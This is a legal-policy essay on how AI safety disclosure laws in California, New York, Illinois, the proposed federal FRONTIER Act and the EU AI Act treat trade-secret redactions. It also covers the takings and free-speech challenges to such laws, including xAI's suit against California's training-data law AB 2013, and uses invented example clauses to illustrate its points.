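> A model crosses our biological threshold if novices who use it complete at least [redaction A] more steps of a laboratory task than novices who use only the internet. [Redaction B] runs the test for us. The task covers [redaction C]. We will not release a model that crosses the threshold until [redaction D]. Redactions A to D protect our trade secrets and public safety.

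The last sentence gives two grounds for four redactions without saying which ground applies to which redaction. Neither fits redaction A, the size of the threshold. The number would not help anyone make a weapon, and it would show a competitor how cautious the company is but not how to build or test a model. The company could give a range instead, but there seems to be little need. If a system card later reports a score and says that the model stayed below the threshold, readers will know that the threshold is above that score anyway. The redaction is probably unjustified, and it is harmful because, without the number, nobody outside the company can tell whether it kept its promise.

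Redaction B hides the evaluator's name, which would be of almost no use to a competitor. The company may have promised the evaluator confidentiality, but that is not a permitted ground for redaction. The company could have written "an independent laboratory" instead, because California requires developers to explain how they use third parties but not to name them. A reader could check whether the evaluator lists the company as a client.

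The company has a much better case for redaction C. A list of the steps at which novices usually fail could show an attacker which problems to solve, and the company may have spent a lot of money designing the task. The company could still say how many stages of the process the task covers and whether it leaves any out. But the redaction protects nothing if the evaluator has already published the task.

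Redaction D probably hides some material that should be public along with material that should stay secret. Technical details of a filter for dangerous answers could help users get around it, and a rival might copy the design. But the redaction also hides how well the filter has to work and who decides whether it does, so readers can't tell whether the condition for release is very demanding or trivial. The company could say that it will delay release until outside testers have failed to get dangerous instructions in a stated number of attempts.

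A reader may still misjudge a redaction because she does not know what competitors already know. SB 53 requires the report on a new model to include a way to contact the developer, so she can ask for a range or a fuller explanation. If the answer is poor, she can complain to the Attorney General, but she cannot sue over the redaction herself.

### Counting redactions in 2026 documents

SB 53 does not create a register of redactions or require developers to report them to the state. The state's annual summaries cover incidents and employees' complaints, not redactions. Anyone who wants to know how often developers redacted information in 2026 therefore has to check the published frameworks and model reports one by one.

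Simply counting redactions would be misleading, because one redaction can hide a single number or ten pages. A better review would record which of the ten topics each redaction affects, what justification the developer gives, and whether the remaining text still provides the information the law requires. It should also distinguish redactions from details the developer never wrote down.

The duties to explain and to keep the original apply only to information a company redacts, not to information it leaves out. Suppose one company writes "we test for biological risks with a 40-step task" and blacks out the number, while another writes "we test for biological risks using appropriate methods". The first has to justify the redaction and keep the number for five years, while the second has neither duty, though it has told the public less. Google likewise redacted nothing when it declined to state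 its training compute for the Transparency Index.

A developer that wants to avoid scrutiny therefore has good reason to write vaguely from the start, and a document with no redactions may be less informative than one with several. New York's demand for detail should help with frameworks, but the state still requires only summaries for model reports. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the version of the RAISE Act that New York replaced required developers to record and keep detailed test results, but the final text does not.

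Readers can find some of these omissions by checking a framework against the ten topics and looking for any it covers only in general terms. They can also compare successive versions. If last year's framework gave a threshold and this year's does not, the company has removed information without marking a redaction, and it may have to publicly justify the removal as a material change.

The law is less clear when a company has a long internal framework and publishes a shorter one. Developers must publish the framework they write, implement and comply with. If employees follow the longer document, the published version is arguably a redacted copy, and the company should mark and explain what it left out. A developer would reply that the short document is the framework and the long one only contains instructions for carrying it out.

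### Whether the threat of penalties is enough

Hattingh (2025), a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, criticised this approach in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, published two weeks before California's governor signed SB 53. The bills it discussed, in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan, all let developers redact what they thought necessary to protect trade secrets, with no process for checking their claims. Hattingh argues that without a way to test weak claims, the law in effect presumes that every redaction is valid.

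Officials have lost much of their access to unredacted documents since Hattingh's article. The article describes a New York bill that let the Attorney General and the state's homeland-security division request the unredacted document, but the final RAISE Act contains no such right, and California's bill never did. This weakens one defense of these laws, that officials may look at the originals. Defenders can also argue that developers risk penalties if they abuse the right to redact, and Hattingh concedes that possible government scrutiny might discourage excessive claims. Officials could regain some access through new rules in New York, or through proposals such as a New York State Senate bill that would let them inspect unredacted reports by outside verifiers.

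Penalties for false statements are not very well suited to deterring improper redactions. California, New York and Illinois all ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and for large developers the ban also covers statements about compliance with their frameworks. A developer that hides a bad score and describes the missing text as "routine results" may well break this rule. But "we removed this to protect a trade secret" is mainly a statement about the commercial value of information, so the rule may not cover it. Even if it does, the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith will often apply when the law is unclear.

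A better argument for an Attorney General is that a document with unnecessary redactions does not comply with the law, because large developers can also be penalized for failing to publish a compliant document. Even then, California's maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, though bad publicity could cost it more. The Attorney General must also have reason to suspect a problem, and the published explanation may not provide one. The most likely source of a tip is someone inside the company who has seen the unredacted version, and SB 53 protects some employees who report violations.

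The threat of penalties should discourage outright lies, since the developer has to keep the evidence and its employees may know the truth. It will do much less to discourage doubtful claims. Illinois's auditors may help from 2028. Hattingh doubts that auditors who are chosen by the developer and have many other things to check will have the interest or expertise to settle arguments about trade secrets. Even without settling those arguments, though, an auditor could notice that a company has blacked out a number it published the year before.

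Penalties and better enforcement do not help when a redaction is lawful but hides something the public needs to know. Hattingh calls this the more fundamental issue and gives the example of a new and efficient safety test that a competitor could copy if it knew the basic idea. The developer might then be entitled to redact the whole description, and readers could not judge whether the test was any good. Hattingh therefore proposes a public-interest exception and considers it more important than a procedure for challenging redactions.

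### What the federal bills would change

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would deal with part of Hattingh's objection. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Developers that redact a publication would have to send the unredacted version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. They would always have to justify their redactions, because the bill lacks the state laws' exception for explanations that would themselves reveal too much. The Under Secretary could set standards for these justifications.

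However, the bill would make redactions easier to defend. It requires only that their purpose be to protect one of the listed interests, not that they be necessary. It also adds an undefined ground, the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", which could cover most of what a safety framework is supposed to explain if read broadly. In the invented passage, the company could use this ground to redact its whole condition for release without claiming that any of it was a trade secret.

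The rules on audits are confusing. Under one provision, officials receive a redacted copy of the auditor's report. But the developer must also publish that report, and the general rule would then require the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Congress would need to specify which provision prevails.

The rules are clearer for the largest companies, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation, which would send its assessments to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not redact an assessment before the government saw it. Any confidentiality terms the developer imposed on the organisation would have to be narrow, and the assessment would have to describe any material limits on access.

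The bill would also ban new state obligations. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says this ban is aimed at laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois. If the bill displaced those laws, officials would see more of what developers remove, but the public would lose the requirement that redactions be necessary. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that a separate Senate draft would also override state AI laws.

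## What European Union law lets regulators, customers and the public see

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives officials much broader rights to see developers' information than they have in California, New York and Illinois, where they have no express right to see developers' unredacted safety documents. The Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and applies to any company that puts one on the EU market, including American developers. Companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risks have further duties. The main regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

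### What each audience receives

The European Commission's online copy of *Article 53* of the AI Act sets out developers' disclosure duties. A developer must write technical documentation covering how it trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations, and must give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. This duty has no exception for trade secrets.

The developer must give a company that builds on the model, for example to make hospital software, enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to comply with the Act. Trade secrets limit this disclosure, because the Act expressly preserves the need to protect them and other confidential business information.

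Article 53 requires developers to publish only one document, a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. Developers that release a model's weights and other details under an open-source licence must still publish this summary, but they need not prepare the documents for officials and customers unless the model poses systemic risks.

Many developers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice, which they can use to show that they comply with EU law. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to answer a customer's request for further necessary information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. The AI Office can request information beyond the standard documentation if it needs it. The chapter only encourages developers to consider making some of the documented information public.

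### Dates and enforcement

Article 53 and the Act's confidentiality rules have applied since August 2, 2025, but the provision on fines for developers of general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026 (European Union, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). The Commission's other enforcement powers, such as requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering a recall, began the same day (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). For models already on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply (Eduverse, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*).

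The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but left Article 53 and the confidentiality rules unchanged. It also lets the AI Office inspect a company's EU premises, copy its records and question its staff if the company makes both a model and the product built on it. These powers concern the Act's rules for products, not the duties in Article 53. If the AI Office finds a violation in such a case, it must publish the company's name and the main content of its decision, taking account of confidential information.

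### What the training summary leaves out

Developers have to write the public summary on the standard form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary is meant mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, though the Commission also expects researchers to use it to study a model's risks.

How much a developer must say depends on where the data came from. It must name large public datasets. For data it scraped from the internet, it must describe its crawlers, say when it collected the data, and list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list 5%, or 1,000 domains. If the developer trained on the output of another company's model that is on the market, it must name that model. But it need only give the amount of text, images and other kinds of data in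 very broad ranges, and it need not disclose the mix of sources.

The form asks for little about licensed data, on the ground that the copyright holders are parties to the licences and so already know what was licensed. That works for a publisher that sold its archive, but not for an author whose publisher never told her about the sale, or for a researcher who wants to know whether a model was trained on specialist papers on viruses. The developer must name other private datasets obtained from third parties only if they are already publicly known, though it must still describe those that are not in general terms.

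If a website is not on the list, its owner can ask whether the developer used the site's content. The Commission recommends that developers answer, but they don't have to. If the summary itself is inadequate, the Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Few developers published a summary of their training content in the first months. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively and found only five summaries as of January 12, 2026. None came from a major developer, although many major developers had released updated models. The search took place before the Commission could fine anyone, so it is poor evidence of what developers do when they can be fined.

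### One source, three audiences

Suppose a developer trains a model on the archive of a company that publishes biology journals. It may have paid for a licence, or it may have scraped the publisher's website. The annexes to the Act require the documents for officials and for customers to cover the type and provenance of training data, and officials must also learn how the developer obtained and selected it. The three audiences would learn roughly the following:

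| Audience | If the developer licensed the archive | If the developer scraped the website |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Type and provenance of the data, and the publisher's name if the Office needs it | The same |
| Companies building on the model | Type and provenance, but perhaps not the name | The same |
| Public | That the developer used licensed text, but not whose | The domain name if it is in the top 10%; otherwise a general description |

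The developer might tell a customer only that the archive was "licensed scientific text". If the customer asked for the publisher's name, the developer could reply that the name was a trade secret or that the licence was confidential. The developer could not give the AI Office that answer if the Office needed the name for its work.

The public may therefore learn more about material that a developer took without asking than about material it paid for. This is strange if the summary is meant to show what went into a model, but less so if its main purpose is to help copyright holders find out whether a developer has copied their work.

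### What officials may do with the information

*Article 78* of the European Union's AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect the trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information they obtain. They may request only data they strictly need to assess risks and exercise their powers, and they must delete it once they no longer need it.

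These duties fall on the people who receive the information. A developer can argue that a request goes further than necessary, but it cannot refuse a proper request just because the answer is a trade secret.

Article 78 allows some disclosure. It makes an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, which include revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. Authorities may also still exchange information, issue warnings, and share confidential material with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. The AI Office could therefore warn people about a dangerous model, but Article 78 gives nobody outside government a right to demand the information behind the warning.

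A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises Article 78 for favouring companies, because officials may disclose information only where "strictly necessary" while a company can often block access merely by claiming confidentiality. The first point seems to misread the Act, since those words limit what officials may request, not what they may disclose. The second point is more serious, because Article 78 sets no procedure for testing whether a company's claim is true.

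### What the Code of Practice lets developers remove

The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act* reports that more than 25 companies, including Amazon, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, had signed the Code by autumn 2025. The Code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to the most advanced models. The chapter requires a safety framework and, for each model, a "Model Report" on the risks and the developer's precautions.

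The AI Office must have access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, though a developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim one. The developer may redact only what national security laws require, so it can't remove trade secrets. Some of the contents would be very valuable to a competitor. For example, the report might describe a new architecture that makes models much more efficient, or findings about how to improve a model's capabilities. The report must also explain why the developer chose its outside evaluator, or why it did not use one.

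The public version can be much shorter. Developers must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They need not publish a summary for a model that counts under the Code as "similarly safe or safer". They may remove details whose publication would weaken their safety or security measures, as well as "sensitive commercial information", which seems to be a broader category than trade secrets. Unlike California's law, the Code's publication clause does not require a developer to mark what it has removed or give a reason.

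In the earlier example of a model that helped novices towards a biological weapon more than its developer expected, the AI Office would receive the result in full, while the public might get only a high-level description. If the developer left the result out of the public version, the AI Office could at least compare that version with the full one. Readers can compare the European summary with the Californian report, because a large developer that sells the same model in both places has to satisfy both sets of rules. A fact missing from the summary may appear in the report.

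The Code also requires reports on some incidents that the American state laws leave out, such as the theft of a model's weights when it causes no death or injury. A developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights, within five days of learning that its model was involved. Developers send these reports to the AI Office and sometimes to national authorities, and the Code does not require a public version.

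### When a company claims a secret against an individual

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice limited companies' power to decide for themselves what is secret. The case, *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), began when a mobile-phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had reached its assessment, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law. Dun & Bradstreet declined to explain fully, citing trade secrets.

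*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) explains that, under the Court's decision, a company in this position must at least give the disputed information to a court or a competent authority, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the individual may see. The company cannot withhold all information, and what it provides must be intelligible. A member state may not pass a law under which trade secrets always take priority.

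If the company makes the decision, its refusal stands unless the individual can afford to sue, and she must then argue about information she has never seen. After this ruling, someone other than the company has to read the information. The individual may still lose or get only part of what she wanted, but the company can't defeat her request merely by calling the information a trade secret. If the same procedure applied to the invented safety framework in the previous section, the company would have to show a judge the threshold it had blacked out and explain what harm publishing it would do.

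The Court had taken a similar view in *Antea Polska*, a 2022 case about public contracts. Public bodies must ask for evidence when a bidder claims that part of its bid is secret. Even if the claim is valid, they should disclose the essential content of that part in a neutral form where they can.

Neither ruling gives the public a general right to information about AI models. The GDPR right in *Dun & Bradstreet* belongs to people about whom a company has made an automated decision. A journalist who wants a developer's biological test score has no comparable right.

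### Whether Article 53 reconciles secrecy with transparency

Margoni and King argue that, if authorities apply the Court's approach to the AI Act, a developer can withhold information only if it meets the EU definition of a trade secret and there is no overriding reason to disclose it, such as a duty under EU law. The Trade Secrets Directive treats disclosure that EU law requires as lawful, so a developer cannot use the directive to escape the duty to publish a summary. They would also read "confidential business information" as another name for trade secrets. Otherwise, companies could use the phrase to protect almost anything.

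Margoni and King doubt that a summary of training data would often reveal a real trade secret. European courts regularly reject vague claims, such as that "all company information" is secret, and much training data comes from collections that anyone can use, such as Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. A developer's method of choosing its data is more likely to qualify as a trade secret. But the summary form does not ask for the method, and competitors could not reliably work it out from a list of sources, because different methods can select similar data. Margoni and King accept that some datasets qualify, such as medical images that a company has paid experts to label.

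This argument is convincing for a list of names. There is a stronger case for keeping the exact proportions of each source secret, but the form does not require those either.

Margoni and King are less satisfied with the system in practice, because they think the form leaves too much to developers' discretion and often lets them give a general description where copyright holders need a name. They propose that developers publish identifiers for the main public and scraped datasets, broad categories for licensed ones, and figures on how well they respected website owners' refusals to let their content be used. A developer that wanted to keep something secret would file a specific claim with the authorities, who could inspect the data in a secure computing environment. The authorities would give reasons for their decisions, which courts could review, and would keep a public register of anonymised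 rulings so that companies could see which claims fail.

*Dun & Bradstreet* may not require any of this. The Court was interpreting an individual right under the GDPR, whereas Article 53 gives no individual a right to see a particular dataset. The Commission can also reply that it has already weighed the interests, since its notice describes the form as the product of a "careful balancing exercise" between transparency and trade secrets. If the form does not require the name of a licensed archive, the developer can omit it without claiming secrecy, which leaves no claim for an authority to review. Independent review would help when a developer withholds something the form requires. To require further disclosure, the Commission would have to change the form.

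### An informed regulator and an uninformed public

Even with these changes, the most sensitive material would go only to officials. Regulators may learn a great deal while the public learns little, which is a serious objection to the European approach as a whole. The summary that the Act requires developers to publish covers training data. For test results, the public depends mainly on a voluntary Code that allows developers to shorten them. If the AI Office overlooked a bad result or failed to act on it, outsiders would have trouble finding out because they could not see the same evidence. Regulators do miss such evidence, as happened with Vioxx.

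The objection does not show that officials should receive less. The AI Office, unlike the public, can order a company to act, and it can examine training methods and details of biological tests that nobody should publish. But the reasons for confidentiality are much weaker for the test scores, thresholds and evaluators' names in a Model Report.

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, which is about automated decisions such as those on loans and jobs, proposes that companies publish their systems' error rates, which reveal no trade secrets. If the errors fell much more heavily on some groups than on others, the company would have to explain why and might have to disclose more. Developers of frontier models could publish scores and thresholds while showing their methods only to the AI Office, and a score close to the threshold would be a reason to ask for more. The Code could include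 such a rule without an amendment to the Act, but the Code is voluntary, so the rule would bind only the developers that agreed to it.

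## Writing a disclosure law that survives a constitutional challenge

An American legislature could require every frontier developer to publish its scores and thresholds, including developers that would never sign a voluntary code, but a company could challenge the law under the US Constitution. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. SB 53 and the laws of New York and Illinois reduce the risk of a Fifth Amendment challenge by letting developers redact trade secrets. California also has a law on training data with no such exception, and xAI has been trying to block it since December 2025.

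### How a promise of secrecy can create a right to compensation

When a state makes a company publish a trade secret, the company loses its property in the secret, even though the state does not acquire it. That property is the ability to keep others from using the information, which ends once the information is public. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets that state law recognises as property. Whether the government owed Monsanto compensation depended largely on what the law guaranteed when the company submitted its data.

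To sell its pesticides in the United States, Monsanto had to register them with the Environmental Protection Agency and submit their formulas along with health, safety and environmental data. Congress changed the secrecy rules for this data twice. Judge Lucy Koh's opinion in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) describes how the Supreme Court treated each resulting period. She wrote it for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

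Until 1972, the pesticide statute contained no rule on whether the agency could disclose the data. The Court held that Monsanto could not reasonably have expected secrecy in those years. Pesticides had long been heavily regulated and a matter of public concern, so the company had to recognize that the government might one day decide to make the data public.

From 1972 to 1978, companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the statute forbade the agency to disclose that data. Monsanto had relied on that explicit promise, so disclosing data from this period could be a taking.

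In 1978, Congress allowed the EPA to disclose all health, safety and environmental data about pesticides, even trade secrets, though it kept some protection for manufacturing and quality-control processes. Companies that submitted data after that knew the terms. In return, they got permission to sell their pesticides in the United States, and a company that preferred to keep its data secret could sell only abroad. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto, the Supreme Court said this exchange could "hardly be called a taking", as long as the conditions were rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

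A legislature that promises secrecy may therefore have to pay compensation if it later allows publication. If California published the reports on internal use that it now exempts from public-records requests, a developer might compare them to Monsanto's data from 1972 to 1978. The comparison would be imperfect, since an exemption from records requests is not a promise never to publish. Still, a legislature could avoid the argument by stating from the start when officials may publish what they receive.

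### Two judges with different reasons

According to *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026), a court has only once struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. Massachusetts had ordered tobacco companies to disclose their products' ingredients without providing a way to compensate them. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court held the law unconstitutional, but the two judges in the majority did not agree on why.

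Judge Selya relied on the total-loss rule, under which a regulation that removes all economically beneficial use of a property is a taking, however good its purpose. Publishing a secret destroys it, and he saw "no principled reason" to treat secrets differently from land. The other judge thought the rule applied only to land. That judge used the more flexible test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), which has three factors:

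- how far the law upsets expectations on which the owner reasonably based an investment;
- how much economic harm it does to the owner;
- the character of the government's action, for instance whether it resembles a seizure or an ordinary adjustment of economic burdens for the common good.

Massachusetts lost under both approaches, so the case gives later courts little guidance on which test to use. In California, Koh's opinion has largely settled that question for now. The case concerned an Oregon law that makes drug companies report on their prices and lets the state publish even a trade secret if the public interest requires it. By the end of 2023, companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets in their reports, and Oregon had published none of them.

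Koh declined to apply the total-loss rule. The Supreme Court had used the *Penn Central* factors in *Monsanto*. It had developed the total-loss rule in a case about land, where it warned owners of other property that new regulation might make it worthless. Koh also thought that the state might publish part of a secret compilation and leave most of its value intact. None of the three *Penn Central* factors helped the drug companies, partly because they had challenged the law on its face, so they had to show that every possible publication would be a taking. If Oregon publishes a particular secret, its owner can still sue over that publication.

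The Supreme Court may still disagree with her. The drug industry has asked it to review the case. Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* reports that in June 2026 the justices asked the federal government whether to take it.

### A summary compared with a full list

Suppose one law requires a developer to describe its training data in general terms, while another requires it to list every dataset and the proportion of each in the mix. The tests would probably apply as follows:

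| | General summary | Full list with proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | No, because the detailed recipe stays secret | Possibly, if a court treats the list as a property of its own |
| Expectations | Weak claim for models trained after the law passed, stronger for earlier ones | The same, though few developers would have expected to publish their whole recipe |
| Economic harm | Probably small | Possibly large, since rivals could copy the mix |
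| Character of the action | Ordinary product information | Harder to defend if a regulator could read the list in private |

The outcome for the full list depends heavily on what the court counts as the property. Under *Penn Central*, judges compare the value the government has taken with the value that remains. If the property is the list alone, nothing remains after publication. If the property is everything the developer knows about training, the developer loses one part and keeps its filtering methods, code and weights. The developer will argue for the first description and the state for the second, and trade-secret cases do not settle who is right. A list of names without proportions would be safer for the state because it keeps part of the compilation secret under either description.

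Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that a state can present disclosure as a condition of doing business there, which companies may accept or refuse. That argument is much weaker for models already on the market when the law passes, because their developers can no longer opt out.

### What California's training-data law made companies publish

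California passed AB 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, even for free, must post a "high-level summary" of its training data on their website. The law covers systems released since January 2022. It applies to companies of any size but exempts some systems for security, aircraft and national defence.

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics that the summary must address. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (a range is enough), whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, when the developer collected it, and how the developer cleaned it. The law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's general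 law against unfair competition.

The phrase "high-level" leaves developers a lot of room to decide how much detail to disclose. OpenAI published one account for its systems, which groups the data into public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says collection began around 2018. xAI's summary also names broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes Anthropic's summary as high-level and general too, and OpenAI's as particularly so.

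An illustrator could learn from such a summary which kind of source to investigate, but not whether a company had trained on her drawings. The European form requires more detail, including a list of scraped domains. If these American summaries satisfy AB 2013, the law does not appear to destroy any trade secret.

### Why xAI lost the first round

xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, and made three claims. The first was that its choice of datasets is a trade secret and that forced publication takes it without compensation, under both the total-loss rule and *Penn Central*. The second was that AB 2013 unlawfully compels the company to speak. According to the National Law Review, xAI pointed out that legislators had hoped the summaries would help people find bias in AI systems, and argued that this purpose should trigger the strictest review. Sokhansanj finds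 that unpersuasive because the law itself does not ask developers to report on bias.

xAI's third claim was that the law is too vague. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* gives "high-level summary" and "dataset" as examples of terms that xAI considered too unclear to obey. This claim is hard to reconcile with the first, because a company that cannot tell how much detail the law requires will struggle to prove that it requires revealing a secret. xAI might answer that the uncertainty is harmful because it pushes cautious companies to publish too much rather than risk a lawsuit. California's Attorney General could weaken both claims by announcing that summaries like OpenAI's are enough to comply.

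xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it during the case. To get one, it had to show that it was likely to win. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law (1)* (2026) quotes his complaint that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. As Musser explains, the company had not shown that the law's high-level disclosures threatened any trade secret. Following Koh's opinion, Bernal treated the summaries as likely commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects less strongly, and found that xAI would probably lose on that claim as well.

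xAI had a real difficulty here, because it had to describe a secret in order to prove that it had one. However, courts can receive such evidence under seal. The company could have shown Bernal a particular dataset or method and explained which of the 12 topics would expose it.

Bernal's refusal to grant the injunction was a prediction based on an early record, not a ruling that AB 2013 is constitutional, and xAI could still win at trial with better evidence. He has paused the case while the Ninth Circuit decides whether he should have granted the injunction. If the appeals court agrees with him, xAI's claims will remain open, although the court's reasoning on free speech could settle much of the argument. Meanwhile, developers still have to publish the information the law requires.

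### The free-speech argument on appeal

The appeal turns largely on how closely judges should examine a law that forces a company to publish facts about its product. They have three tests to choose from:

| Test | What it asks of the state | Who wants it for AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* review, named after a 1985 case on lawyers' advertising | The required statement is factual and uncontroversial, and the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome | California |
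| Intermediate scrutiny | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is not more extensive than necessary | Bernal applied it |
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and fits it closely | xAI |

xAI set out much of its argument in a brief supporting the drug companies, xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026). It argues that the Supreme Court relaxed its review for companies that were already advertising, so that a state could make them correct or complete what they told customers. A company that prefers to keep quiet about its training data is not advertising anything. If a state may demand any fact that might interest a buyer, xAI argues, it could demand to know how Hermès prices its bags or whether a carmaker privately prefers a competitor's model.

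California calls the summaries "classic commercial speech" in its brief, quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). It argues that the summaries help people compare systems and judge where a model's biases or limits may come from, and that xAI still has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. In its reply, xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect.

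Supporters of the law include Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that compares the summary to an ingredient label. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also favours relaxed review, arguing that accurate information about products helps people decide for themselves. Knight is a free-speech organisation, so its support makes it harder to present the case as a contest between free speech and regulation.

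Koh's opinion gives California a strong position in the Ninth Circuit. She treated product-specific facts as commercial speech even when a company reports them only because the law requires it, and she upheld the Oregon law under intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the easier test applied. She distinguished an earlier case about a California law that required social-media companies to say what they considered hate speech or disinformation. That law forced companies to take positions on political questions, whereas the Oregon reports concerned costs and prices.

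Still, xAI's worry about where this power ends is reasonable, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer about it at the hearing on November 18, 2026. One possible answer is that consumer curiosity alone is generally not a substantial interest, as Koh acknowledged, and that a demand can also fail if it is broader than necessary. But those limits mean little unless judges apply them seriously. xAI thinks Koh did not, because she relied on common sense to accept that price reports would help buyers negotiate.

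Popular AI reports that the Ninth Circuit had not published a decision as of November 28. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that if the court rules for xAI under strict scrutiny, the decision could endanger almost any disclosure law, while a win for xAI on takings or vagueness would probably do less damage beyond AB 2013. SB 53's right to redact would be little help against a free-speech ruling, because developers must still publish reports they might prefer not to write.

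### Drafting a law with these cases in mind

A legislature that wanted developers to publish the results of biological tests, without a trade-secret exception, could write something like this invented clause:

> This Act applies to models that a developer begins to train after January 1, 2028. For each model, the developer shall file with the Office its score on every biological-risk test, the threshold it applies, and a description of the test that omits laboratory methods. The developer may not release the model until it has filed. The Office shall publish the filing and does not promise to keep any part of it secret. A developer that believes publication has destroyed a trade secret must ask an arbitrator to set compensation before it sues.

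The start date gives developers the notice that Monsanto had after 1978. It also avoids AB 2013's problem with older models, which may be the strongest basis for xAI's takings claim. xAI complains that it learned of that law only after a full year in business. California replies that a company in a new industry should have expected regulation, and Hattingh largely agrees. xAI also argues that pesticide makers kept their expectations of secrecy despite decades of regulation, but the Supreme Court protected those expectations only for the years when Congress had explicitly promised secrecy.

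The clause mostly requires companies to disclose facts. Requiring a company to report a model's score is easier to defend than requiring it to explain why it thinks the model is safe enough to release, which calls for an opinion. Even Judge Bea, who dissented from Koh's free-speech ruling, accepted that Oregon could probably require basic facts such as list prices and sales revenue, but he objected to making companies explain their pricing strategy. In November 2026, the same court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The blocked reports involve more estimation and judgment, so a duty to predict what an AI model could do may also be harder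 to defend.

The Office would publish the results instead of the company. Koh noted that courts have repeatedly approved this arrangement because the company does not have to deliver the government's chosen message to its own customers. AB 2013 and SB 53 both make developers publish the information themselves, so defenders of those laws cannot use that argument. A legislature could fix this with a small amendment.

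Musser recommends both refusing to promise secrecy and providing for arbitration. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court approved a system in which companies had to go to arbitration before they could ask a court for more compensation. This makes a court much less likely to strike down the whole law, because a company that has lost its property can be paid. The drawback is that a state would have to set aside money for claims it can't predict, and a developer might value its secrets very highly.

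### Whether a state can make secrecy the price of a licence

The clause makes developers give up secrecy in exchange for permission to release a model. Musser reports that some scholars think this kind of exchange is unconstitutional. Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government cannot always require people to give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit, even one it was free to refuse. Others think that if the statute never promised secrecy, the company has no takings claim.

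The Supreme Court has given the objectors some support. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government demanded 47% of raisin growers' crop and argued that they got the right to sell the rest in return. The Court refused to treat this as a voluntary exchange like Monsanto's. In 1987, it had similarly denied that building on one's own land is a government benefit. Developers can release most AI models today without a licence, so they could argue that a state offering one in exchange for disclosure would be giving them only a freedom they already had.

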